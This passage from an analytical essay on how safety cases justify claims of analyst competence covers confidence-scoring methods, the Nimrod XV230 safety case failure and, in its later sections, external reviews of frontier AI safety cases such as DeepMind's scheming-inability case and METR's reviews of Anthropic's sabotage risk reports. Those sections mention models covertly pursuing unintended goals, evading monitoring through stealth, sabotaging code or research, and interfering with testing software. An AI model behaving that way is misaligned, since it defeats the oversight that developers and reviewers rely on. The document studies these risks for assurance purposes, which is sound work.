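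Nair and colleagues showed nine practitioners a presentation and a demonstration video of their software, then asked for opinions. Six agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments, and five agreed that they would use it. In a later survey of 21 experts, which Graydon and Holloway describe, 13 agreed or strongly agreed about accuracy. The surveys suggest that users may accept the tool, but Nair and colleagues did not test whether high scores go to good hazard logs. To test that, researchers would have to score hazard logs with known gaps and see whether the worst logs received the lowest scores.

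### NASA's review of the methods

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for quantifying confidence, including this one. Five use Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities. Six use evidential reasoning or related theories, and one uses weighted averages. For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce a published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the result remained plausible.

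They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example too unclear to vary. In six techniques, strong evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence for others.

One counterexample concerns the completeness of a hazard list. Zhao and colleagues had used a Bayesian network to calculate 89.5 per cent confidence that a system was safe, with 85 per cent confidence that its hazard list was complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the second figure. Raising it to 99.9 per cent increased confidence in safety to only 90.0 per cent. Cutting it to 0.1 per cent, which means being almost certain that the list had gaps, still left confidence in safety at 86.4 per cent.

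The fault lies in one table of the network, which gives at least an 80 per cent chance that the premises are adequate even when the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary" and said that, in practice, experts should discuss its values. But an assessor who sees only the final percentage has no reason to check the table.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a counterexample shows only that a technique can fail, but they place the burden of proof on those who propose a technique, because one plausible example is weak evidence that it works. They suggest checking whether different people reach similar scores for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system receive similar scores, and whether systems whose arguments score low have more accidents and incidents. They also note that every technique needs data on how strongly each kind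 of evidence supports each kind of claim, and that nobody has trustworthy data on this.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most commonly assessed confidence by having colleagues review the case, searching for specific doubts that would undermine a claim, and comparing the case with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, so this preference may be less widespread than it appears.

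### Judging the argument before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a method, part of their Assurance 2.0 approach to building and judging safety cases, that they say avoids these counterexamples. Assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound and deal with specific doubts about it, and they attach probabilities only after that. An argument that rests on a claim nobody believes should fail at the first stage.

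The method treats completeness of the hazard list as a sideclaim, meaning a condition that must hold for the claims below to support the claim above. Confidence in the sideclaim multiplies confidence in everything else. In Zhao and colleagues' example, confidence that the engineers have eliminated the listed hazards is 90 per cent. With 85 per cent confidence in completeness, the result is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. With 99.9 per cent it is 89.9 per cent. With 0.1 per cent it would be 0.09 per cent, but Bloomfield and Rushby would already have rejected the case as unsound. (They misquote the NASA figure as 0.01 per cent, which does not affect their point.)

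The multiplication repairs this counterexample. The case of the two incompetent engineers is different, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not discuss it in their reply. They would presumably expect a reviewer to notice that "there is information on competency" does not imply "the engineers are competent", so the reviewer's judgement would prevent the error before any calculation began. The method is only as safe as that first review, and Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with worked examples instead of a trial with real assessors.

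Their rules still help to show how much a competence claim can contribute. Inferring that a list is complete because competent people produced it requires at least four premises, such as that they had enough time and a suitable method. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident in each premise and the premises are independent, confidence that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the premises may depend on one another in unknown ways, the assessor can justify only 60 per cent confidence, which is 100 per cent minus 10 per cent for the doubt about each premise.

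The loss of confidence grows with the number of premises. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the same two calculations to part of a safety case about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks. To reach 95 per cent confidence in a claim with seven components, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each. They doubt that assessors could justify such figures, especially for judgements about the future. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these calculations for general use, because the results are very low for large arguments, but keep them for cases where every part has to hold.

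When different lines of evidence support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. The doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, so the combined doubt is 0.5 per cent and the confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply the 99.5 per cent by a 90 per cent confidence that the two lines are diverse and sufficient, and get about 89.5 per cent.

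That is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although a second favourable result should not lower the figure. When the evidence may overlap completely, Bloomfield and Rushby's more cautious rule is to take the larger of the two figures. A writer who is unsure whether a second hazard analysis was independent of the first should use this rule. The second analysis then adds nothing to the figure until there is evidence of independence, though any new hazards it found still belong on the list.

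### Finding whose competence matters most

A more modest use of numbers is to decide what to check first. In a sensitivity analysis, the writer lowers the confidence assigned to one item at a time and sees how far confidence in the top claim falls. The starting figures can be rough because the writer compares the falls and does not treat the final percentage as a measure of safety.

*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) labels each item of evidence with the people who wrote and approved it, the equipment they used, its length, and the times of submission and approval. A program can then lower confidence in everything connected with one engineer at once, to show how doubt about that person affects the safety case. If the top claim depends heavily on, for example, John Smith's ability to operate a test device, the company checks his competence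 before anything goes wrong and has another engineer check his work if he is not competent.

They tried this on an artificial safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page verification report because an approver, Jane Green, had signed it off less than three hours after it was submitted. It then lowered confidence in all her approvals, which covered almost all the verification reports, and confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68 per cent.

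A careful reviewer might well read 29 pages in under three hours, so the warning is weak evidence against her. The size of the fall is more useful because it shows how much of the case depends on one person. That is a reason to check her competence even if every approval took a week. The decimals mean little, and Hobbs and colleagues warn against spurious precision. They also admit that staff could defeat the timing check by leaving a report unread for a couple of days before approving it.

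Sensitivity analysis uses the same kind of network that Graydon and Holloway criticise, but a mistake in its ranking usually does less harm than a mistake in an absolute score. A wrong ranking leads the company to check a competent person unnecessarily or to check people in the wrong order, while a wrong score may lead it to release an unsafe product.

A low ranking is still dangerous if it leads the company to skip a check. In Zhao and colleagues' network, losing nearly all confidence in the hazard list lowered confidence in safety by only about 3 percentage points, so a sensitivity analysis would put the hazard analysts near the bottom of the ranking. The P4's writer can guard against this by setting confidence in the hazard list close to zero before ranking anyone. The model is wrong if confidence in the top claim does not then collapse.

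### A rule of use

A competence claim can stand alone when the conclusion is about the people. The P4's assessment records can support the claim that every member of the HAZOP team met the company's written criteria on 2 March 2026. They can also settle a specific doubt, such as whether anyone on the team understood Bluetooth. An assessor should insist on these claims, because a team's lack of necessary competence is a strong reason to distrust its hazard list.

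A competence claim should only supplement other evidence when the conclusion is that the hazard list is complete. At least one other piece of evidence should be likely to have turned out differently if hazards were missing, such as a blind test, a second analysis by people with a different background, or a comparison with incident reports. With the illustrative figures above, a pass in the blind test gives 80 per cent confidence that the list is complete, and the team's qualifications raise this to about 82 per cent if they provide new information. With the qualifications but no test, confidence is 53 per cent.

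A competence claim cannot make up for a known fault in the analysis. If the team failed the blind test, confidence would fall to 20 per cent, and the team's qualifications would raise it only to about 22 per cent. If the team worked from an outdated design document, never analysed priming, or left out a hazard that appears in incident reports on similar pumps, better CVs would not correct the fault. The company has to redo that part of the analysis and correct the hazard list.

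## How the claim fails, and how a reviewer can tell

A reviewer can hold a fault against a well-qualified team only if someone finds the fault. The faults in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft stayed hidden until after a fatal accident. The aircraft's manufacturer had done much of the analysis and a separate company had acted as independent adviser, so a claim that competent, independent people did the work would have looked sound.

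### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led a two-year inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages by fitting ducts in about 1969 and 1979 and a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989.

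Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the task. In fact it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose the scale of this to its customer.
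- A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third phase. It signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully, and had left a relatively junior person to manage the project without adequate supervision.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

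The hazard log listed the hot duct as hazard H73. BAE left H73 open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later graded the risk "Tolerable". The analysts had identified the source of ignition, but nobody had assessed it properly. A claim that competent people drew up the hazard list would not have covered this failure, so a safety case also needs competence claims about the people who assess each hazard and decide that it needs no further work.

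Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss. BAE responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if BAE was right about the cause, the safety case was defective because BAE left hazards open, and anyone could have counted those hazards in 2004.

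### Records that would have exposed the gaps

A reviewer could have found most of these failures before the accident, without inspecting an aircraft, by asking for the following records.

| Record | What it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|
| Number of hazards at each status on the day of sign-off | Many hazards still open or unclassified |
| The independent adviser's terms of appointment | No clear account of what QinetiQ was to check |
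| The adviser's written comments on each report | No sign that QinetiQ had read the reports |
| Competence assessment of the person managing the project | Too little experience for the task |
| Attendance lists that give each person's role | Too few people who operated the aircraft |
| The evidence for grading H73 "Tolerable" | No adequate assessment |
| Incident reports for the whole fleet | A ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 |

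Some of these records may not have existed, and their absence would also have been a warning. On the fourth row, The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that the inquiry found the ministry's safety manager too inexperienced and not competent enough to manage the project. Haddon-Cave knew which hazard mattered, but a reviewer at the time might well have passed over H73. A reviewer could use the first row without that hindsight or any knowledge of fuel systems.

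Signatures on a safety case are of limited use to a reviewer. A UK government procedure for safety case reports distinguishes several kinds of sign-off. Signatories who "agree" a report state that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. Those who "endorse" it assert that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice. Somebody who knows little about the system can honestly agree a report, and somebody can endorse a report that follows every procedure but omits a hazard. A reviewer should therefore ask what each signatory read and what the signature was meant to confirm.

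In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) described the assumptions behind the failure. One was that the ministry could relax because it had given the safety case to the original manufacturer. People relied on this claim of competence without testing it. He recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases but keep auditing independent, which is close to the compromise of using inside analysts and outside checkers.

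### An appeal to authority

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 kinds of faulty reasoning, including the "appeal to improper/anonymous authority". "The hazard list is complete because experts compiled it" can be an example of this fallacy. The authority is anonymous if the safety case does not identify the experts, and improper if their expertise is in something else, such as insulin pumps without a radio link.

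Relying on experts is common and often reasonable. The University of Arizona's *Appeal to Authority* explains that the appeal becomes a fallacy when the authority is irrelevant and replaces reasoning and evidence. A writer can therefore answer much of the criticism by naming the analysts' roles, showing that their experience fits this system, and explaining how they reached their conclusions.

That answer works better for some expert judgements than for others. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) concluded that experts' estimates of safety risk are no more accurate than other people's, and that combining the estimates does not make them more valid. Yet people have more confidence in an analysis when it uses experts or several opinions. The conclusion about combining estimates is hard to reconcile with the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, where average accuracy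 improved after discussion. The results may differ because the workshop organisers could look up the right answers to their questions, whereas engineers seldom learn the true probability of a rare accident.

Rae and Alexander recommend validating a risk analysis according to how people use it. Suppose the P4 team estimates that a priming overdose will happen once in 100,000 pump-years. If the company uses the figure only to decide which hazard to work on first, a tenfold error may do little harm. If the company uses it to show that the risk is below a legal limit, the same error could lead it to sell an unsafe pump. The team might have enough expertise to rank hazards but far too little to show that the pump meets the limit.

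These findings are about estimating how likely hazards are, not identifying them. A radio-security engineer can describe attacks on a Bluetooth link that a layperson has never heard of, even if neither can say how often those attacks will happen. The case for using experts is therefore stronger for identifying hazards than for estimating their probabilities.

Greenwell and colleagues describe another fallacy, arguing from ignorance. In their example, the writer claims to have identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of any others. The argument is sound only if somebody has searched thoroughly for others and found none. Competence is legitimately relevant here, because how strongly an empty search supports the claim depends on who searched, for how long and by what method.

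Defenders also reply that a competence claim is only secondary support. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) calls additions that strengthen a step in an argument without turning it into a proof "confidence claims". His example is from the guidelines for commercial aircraft software, under which developers show that the software's requirements are verifiable. This gives readers more confidence in the check that the requirements are right, but does not itself show that they are.

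The reply is sound if the primary support exists. A reviewer can check by crossing out every sentence about the team and seeing what remains. The competence claim was secondary if there is still other evidence that the hazard list is complete, but if only the list is left, the claim was the main support, even if the writer didn't intend it to be.

### Process evidence in place of product evidence

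Haddon-Cave listed "audits of process only" among the shortcomings of safety cases. An auditor who checks only process confirms that the meetings took place and that the right people signed the reports, but never asks whether the aircraft has a fire hazard. A competence claim is open to the same objection because it describes the analysts instead of the system.

The best reply to the demand to replace process evidence with product evidence is that passing tests cannot show that a hazard list is complete, so the writer has to explain how the analysts searched for hazards. This does not excuse a writer who ignores product evidence that the list or the assessment is wrong, and a single leaking pump can be such evidence. For the Nimrod, the evidence included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and the duct that ruptured in 2004.

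Product evidence can also mislead. According to Haddon-Cave, those who worked on the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence about the aircraft itself, and it seemed stronger than any analyst's CV. But part of it predated the permanent refuelling modification and the RAF's heavier use of the aircraft since the late 1990s, so it was partly evidence about a different design and pattern of use. A reviewer should check whether a service record, like an analyst's experience, concerns the current system.

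### Looking for confirmation

The person who writes a competence claim usually wants the safety case to succeed, so he will readily find a certificate that supports the claim but may not think to ask which hazards the analyst missed on her last project. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins discuss such objections, including Leveson's argument that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. They reject some as resting on false premises, but consider confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) a credible risk.

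This bias is hard to detect from the text. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking off their list because nobody is likely to write in a safety case that a claim is true because they want it to be. They also assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception. Those choices are reasonable for a list of reasoning errors, but the list would not have prompted a reviewer to ask whether BAE was concealing unfinished work. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare the safety case with records that its writer did not select.

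Supporters of safety cases can reply that any method of assurance depends on people with an interest in the result, and that a written argument at least gives others something to challenge. This is plausible, and the remedy is to make someone other than the writer responsible for looking for contrary evidence. There is little evidence that this remedy works. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety at all, and argue that they should be compared with alternatives such as detailed, prescriptive standards. Until someone makes that comparison, a company should not assume that including a section on independence in its safety case has controlled the bias.

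### Records instead of skill

If reviewers ask for training records, companies will produce them, whether or not their analysts get any better. A safety case that Greenwell and colleagues studied, for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, shows the same problem. One claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises given for it stated only that the planners had specified various parts of the training, and only the fourth had any bearing on whether the design was valid.

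Credentials may also be untrue. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod safety case with the hazard analysis of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of disease. The butcher's document falsely listed "quality awards for excellent service and hygiene standards". It also gave physically impossible cooling speeds and left out the handling of bought-in products, which turned out to be the cause of the outbreak. The inspectors who visited did not notice these problems. Checking the awards would have shown that the document was dishonest, but a reviewer would have had to follow the meat through the shop to find the missing hazard.

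Reviewers need records because an outsider cannot see skill directly, and a company that kept none would be asking for blind trust. The problem is mostly which records reviewers request. Asking for certificates rewards analysts for attending courses, while asking for seeded test results rewards them for finding hazards. Analysts can prepare for a test too, but the easiest way to prepare for a well-run one is to get better at hazard analysis.

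### How assessors reach a judgement

Assessors also have biases. Nair and colleagues interviewed safety experts about how they assess evidence and found that the process varied substantially between experts. Experienced experts often began with an overall opinion on whether the evidence was complete and appropriate. They gave their reasons, such as who had produced the evidence and with which techniques, only when the interviewers questioned them further.

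An assessor's early opinion may be right, since it may draw on years of seeing good and bad safety cases. But an assessor who starts with a favourable impression of a well-known company can find reasons for it in the CVs. If the assessor doesn't state those reasons, neither the writer nor a second assessor can challenge them. The finding matters widely because expert judgement was the most common way of assessing safety evidence in a survey that Nair and colleagues cite.

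Greenwell and colleagues provide a small example of how much reviewers can differ. Two of them independently read the nine-page graphical part of the European airspace safety case. One noted 15 errors in reasoning and the other 18, but only 4 were the same. Part of the difference is trivial, because the first reviewer stopped marking an error that kept recurring. Excluding errors of that type, the first reviewer found 10 and the second found 3, with none in common. Both thought some of the language was ambiguous, but they pointed to different passages.

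Two reviewers are better than one, provided they write down their findings before discussing them. It would also help to read the hazard log and incident reports before the CVs, so that the team's reputation has less influence on the reviewers' first impression.

Rae and Alexander have also written about "probative blindness", in which safety work gives false assurance. A reviewer can test for it by asking whether any result of the work could have changed somebody's mind. QinetiQ's sign-off fails this test, because an adviser who has not read the reports will sign whether they are good or bad. For the P4, the reviewer could ask the independent checker to write down in advance what would make her refuse to approve the hazard list. If she can't think of anything, her approval will add nothing to the case.

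### Signs to look for

Each sign in the table could have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask a question, not to reject the safety case.

| Sign | Question to ask | A good answer for the P4 |
|---|---|---|
| No names or roles | Who analysed which part, and in what role? | A list of roles for each function, with the names available to the reviewer |
| Competence stated for a field and not for this system | Which systems with the same functions have these people analysed? | Two earlier pumps with a Bluetooth link, and the hazards the team missed on them |
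| A reviewer who found nothing | What did you read, how long did you take, and what have you found in other reviews? | Three days on all three delivery modes, and omissions found in earlier lists |
| No record of disagreement | Which hazards did someone propose and the team reject, and who decided? | Minutes that give each rejected hazard and the reason |
| A team that changed after the analysis | Who has edited or closed entries since the analysts left? | A change log, with a competence record for each later editor |
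| Evidence supplied only by the person it describes | Who else saw this work, and may I speak to them? | The client on an earlier project confirms the analyst's role |

Companies may have good reasons, such as privacy, to leave names out of a public document. Roles are often more useful than names because they let the reviewer see who was missing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* requires five roles to be present before a project's safety committee can make decisions, including the design organisation, the customer's representative and the author of the safety case report. An independent adviser is not among the five, although a project can add more. A committee could therefore make decisions without anyone from outside the project to question the author.

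A reviewer may find no errors because the hazard list is excellent. One of the two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study found no errors in a safety case for storing radioactive waste underground in Switzerland. The other noted three and later withdrew one. Both considered it the most convincing of the three cases they read, so the first reviewer was not far wrong. He also found 18 errors in one of the other cases and 8 in the third, which makes it easier to believe that he looked for them in this one. An empty report is much weaker evidence when the reviewer has never found an error in any case.

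The Swiss safety case also lacks a record of disagreement. Its writers let a panel of experts choose which uncertainties to study and described how the panel worked. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that the writers should also have listed some of the scenarios the panel rejected, with the reasons. Without such a list, readers cannot tell whether the experts considered a scenario and dismissed it or never thought of it. Haddon-Cave warns of "false comfort" in consensus and wants somebody at the back of the room to ask awkward questions. Two qualified teams often produce quite different hazard lists, so the members of one team are unlikely to have agreed about everything.

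A reviewer can easily miss a change of team because the original CVs remain true. Suppose a diabetes nurse helps to identify the P4's priming hazards and leaves, and a software manager later marks three of them as closed. The nurse's experience supports the original entries, but not the decision to close them. Something similar happened with the Nimrod when BAE handed the aircraft's open hazards to the ministry's team, which then graded H73 "Tolerable".

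The last sign appeared at the Nimrod handover meetings, where the ministry and QinetiQ accepted BAE's account of its own work. A reviewer can't trace every statement back to an outside witness, because each check relies on evidence that would itself need checking. It makes sense to start with the statements that would do the most damage if false. For the P4, these might be that the team analysed all three delivery modes and that nobody removed a hazard before the list was issued. The reviewer can confirm both from the HAZOP secretary's minutes, as long as the minutes come from the secretary and not from the project manager.

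## What frontier AI developers and regulators now offer as evidence

A reviewer of the P4 could ask for the HAZOP secretary's minutes. A frontier AI model may not have had a HAZOP, and an outsider usually has to rely on what the developer and its outside evaluators choose to publish. The people they describe are mostly those who tested the model or checked the developer's argument. They say much less about who worked out how the model could cause harm.

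Identifying hazards and evaluating a model require different skills. An evaluator tests whether a model can do something already recognized as dangerous, such as help with cyberattacks. Someone identifying hazards has to work out what the dangers are in the first place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability tests show what a model can do but do not directly measure the risk it poses. It also finds that many developers' safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to the access it gets and the setting in which people use it. A team could run every test in such a framework expertly and still miss a hazard that comes from giving the model too much access.

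### DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. It argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to do so: the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to know and use facts about itself and its setting. DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

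Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's safety case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found the safety case more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, so they could check what lay behind each label in its diagram.

DeepMind labelled its support for the premise about situational awareness "expert consensus". It cited two sources on whether a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. One, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require none, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it. DeepMind cited three more papers on the level required, but none establishes that a basic level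 is the right threshold.

Another premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. They also offered two counterexamples: a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital that led to losses of more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases an ordinary change got past ordinary controls without any stealth by staff. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe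 economic harm.

Both labels are claims of competence. "Expert consensus" implies that readers should accept a premise because knowledgeable people agree on it, and "threat modelling" implies that someone with the right skills did an analysis. A reader who trusted DeepMind's reputation would have had little reason to check what supported them. Barrett and colleagues found the gaps by reading the sources, which anyone can do.

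DeepMind described three threat models, in which an AI model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers called these a useful starting point, but found no structured hazard log, no argument that the list was complete and no sign that anyone had used a recognised method of hazard analysis. Many of these gaps would be unremarkable in a research paper. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had published the safety case as research or used it to decide on deployment, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

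### The reviewers' account of themselves

Barrett and colleagues report that six people did the checking, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, but some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

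These statements are more useful than "an expert team" because a reader could find any of them to be false. The author list also shows a tie to the method, since Robin Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, which the team used and concluded had worked well. The tie gives nobody a reason to be lenient with DeepMind, but it is a reason to discount the praise for the method a little.

Before the review's structured work began, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. How readily they spotted problems clearly correlated with their experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance. Such evidence about competence is rare, and it is more encouraging than the results of the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, where experts' standing barely predicted their accuracy. But the team had only six members and published no figures for the correlation. The task was also to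 find faults in a written argument, and someone who does that well may not be good at thinking of hazards the argument never mentions.

The reviewers listed 20 specific doubts about the logic of the safety case, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. The overlap is not a reliable basis for estimating how many doubts remain unidentified, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before compiling their own. They also found that a few significant points from their first reading were missing from the later, structured analysis. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

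On hazards, they mainly advise outside reviewers to work out their own risk pathways (the routes by which a model could cause severe harm) before comparing them with the developer's. Reviewers should each start alone and then discuss their results, so that neither the developer nor a confident colleague limits which pathways they consider.

Some of the team's own pathways to harm begin with an employee's mistake. In one example, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to systems close to live services, the assistant changes their settings, and a colleague approves the change without noticing the danger. Stealth and situational awareness would make such an outcome easier, but neither is necessary. The harm could therefore happen even if DeepMind's test results were entirely correct.

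The reviewers did not quite follow their own advice. They had all read DeepMind's paper, including its threat models, before they brainstormed the pathways as a group. Their list is a useful check on DeepMind's, but not an independent second analysis.

They also recommend naming the organisation, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because this makes criticism easier to give and take. But this also makes it harder for readers to learn who identified the hazards. A developer could meet both needs by signing as an organisation, publishing the analysts' roles, and making their names available to reviewers.

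### Why test results are not enough

DeepMind's safety case relies almost entirely on product evidence, in the form of tests of the model. Barrett and colleagues argue that such evidence cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm unless evidence about process and organisation accompanies it. They describe four ways in which a case built only on tests can fail:

- The developer changes the model after the tests, and nobody shows that the results still apply.
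- The testing software is faulty, or the model has interfered with it.
- Nobody has the authority to stop a release when commercial pressure grows.
- The people who produce and maintain the safety case lack the necessary competence, or work in a culture that discourages bad news.

The reviewers observe that safety-critical industries require companies to assure the competence of people in safety roles, and that AI safety evaluation has no comparable framework. As a sign of the problem, they cite DeepMind's advice to readers to take its human baselines "with a pinch of salt" and its description of some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". They would expect a competence process to catch such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

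Those remarks are weak evidence of incompetence, however. DeepMind's researchers noticed the weaknesses and published them, as competent researchers should. The failure is more of governance than of skill, since there seems to be no rule about what happens next, such as a requirement to recruit more human participants before the results can support a deployment.

The reviewers' criticism of the tests is better grounded. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model realised that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the behaviour tested, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacks basic situational awareness in real use. These judgements concern how well the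 evaluators did their work. Better tests would not make DeepMind's three threat models more complete.

### The objection from safety engineers

Writers on safety cases for frontier AI justify using them by pointing to their success in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this justification holds only if the writers also adopt the methods those industries use, and that the recent literature departs from many of them.

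Most of the examples concern basic practice. One template offers evidence for a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. An influential paper recommends that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although the UK Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases. Much of the literature also treats the safety case as a justification that the developer writes at deployment, whereas safety engineers start it when development begins, so that hazards can still influence the design, and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

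Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents from developers, research groups and the UK's AI Security Institute. None of the work they cite on frontier AI safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, which they attribute to the field's short timescales. They call for closer collaboration between safety engineers and people who know frontier AI well, which implies that neither group has all the competence the task requires. They do not say that the people who wrote the documents lack expertise in safety engineering.

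The critique judges the work instead of its writers' CVs, which is the better kind of evidence. But a departure from standard practice is only indirect evidence of a missed hazard, and a team that draws its diagrams incorrectly may have thought hard about what could go wrong. The critique's three authors also all work in York, where GSN began, and may be readier than most to see a departure from established methods as a fault.

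Feakins and colleagues read a 2025 paper from the AI Security Institute as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite is more plausible, because a more capable and opaque system leaves more to the judgement of the people around it. This fits hazard analysts, who rely more on judgement as checklists and past incidents become less useful.

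The paper leaves open how developers should find the hazards. Its sample argument covers two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by a misaligned model and help with weapons of mass destruction. Both come from earlier sketches, and the paper describes them as two of many. It also states that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify, and raises the question of who should decide. A safety engineer who knew every method in the paper would still need someone to decide which events to identify.

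### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about who wrote and checked its reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four authors, two internal reviewers and an independent reviewer, METR, which evaluates frontier models. The report concerns the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. Readers can look up the earlier work of each person named, but those who identified the ways a model could do harm may not be among them.

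METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other materials. METR still had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. A safety case that cites the review should state these limits next to METR's conclusion.

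METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, and published a further review when Anthropic revised the text. METR again saw an unredacted version, and agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also drew on its own measurements of the length of tasks the model can complete, which it had not collected for this purpose. Those measurements, a good example of an evaluator's skill, help show how much harm a model could do if it tried, but they don't help identify new ways it might try.

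METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026, updated in May) concludes that the report does not adequately support that claim. This doesn't mean that the risk is high. Disagreeing publicly is better evidence of independence than a declaration would be, because a reviewer afraid of losing access would have been tempted to agree.

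In each of these reviews, METR examined an argument about a threat that Anthropic had chosen. METR's agreement that one threat is small can't show that Anthropic's list of threats is complete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to hazard identification, because METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. But it covered only misaligned agents, not every hazard those companies face.

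Relying on a developer for access can give an evaluator a conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors may believe their future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. An evaluator that charged nothing would still have this reason to be cautious about criticising the developer, and the usual declarations about pay and shares would not reveal it.

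### Evaluators on the developer's premises

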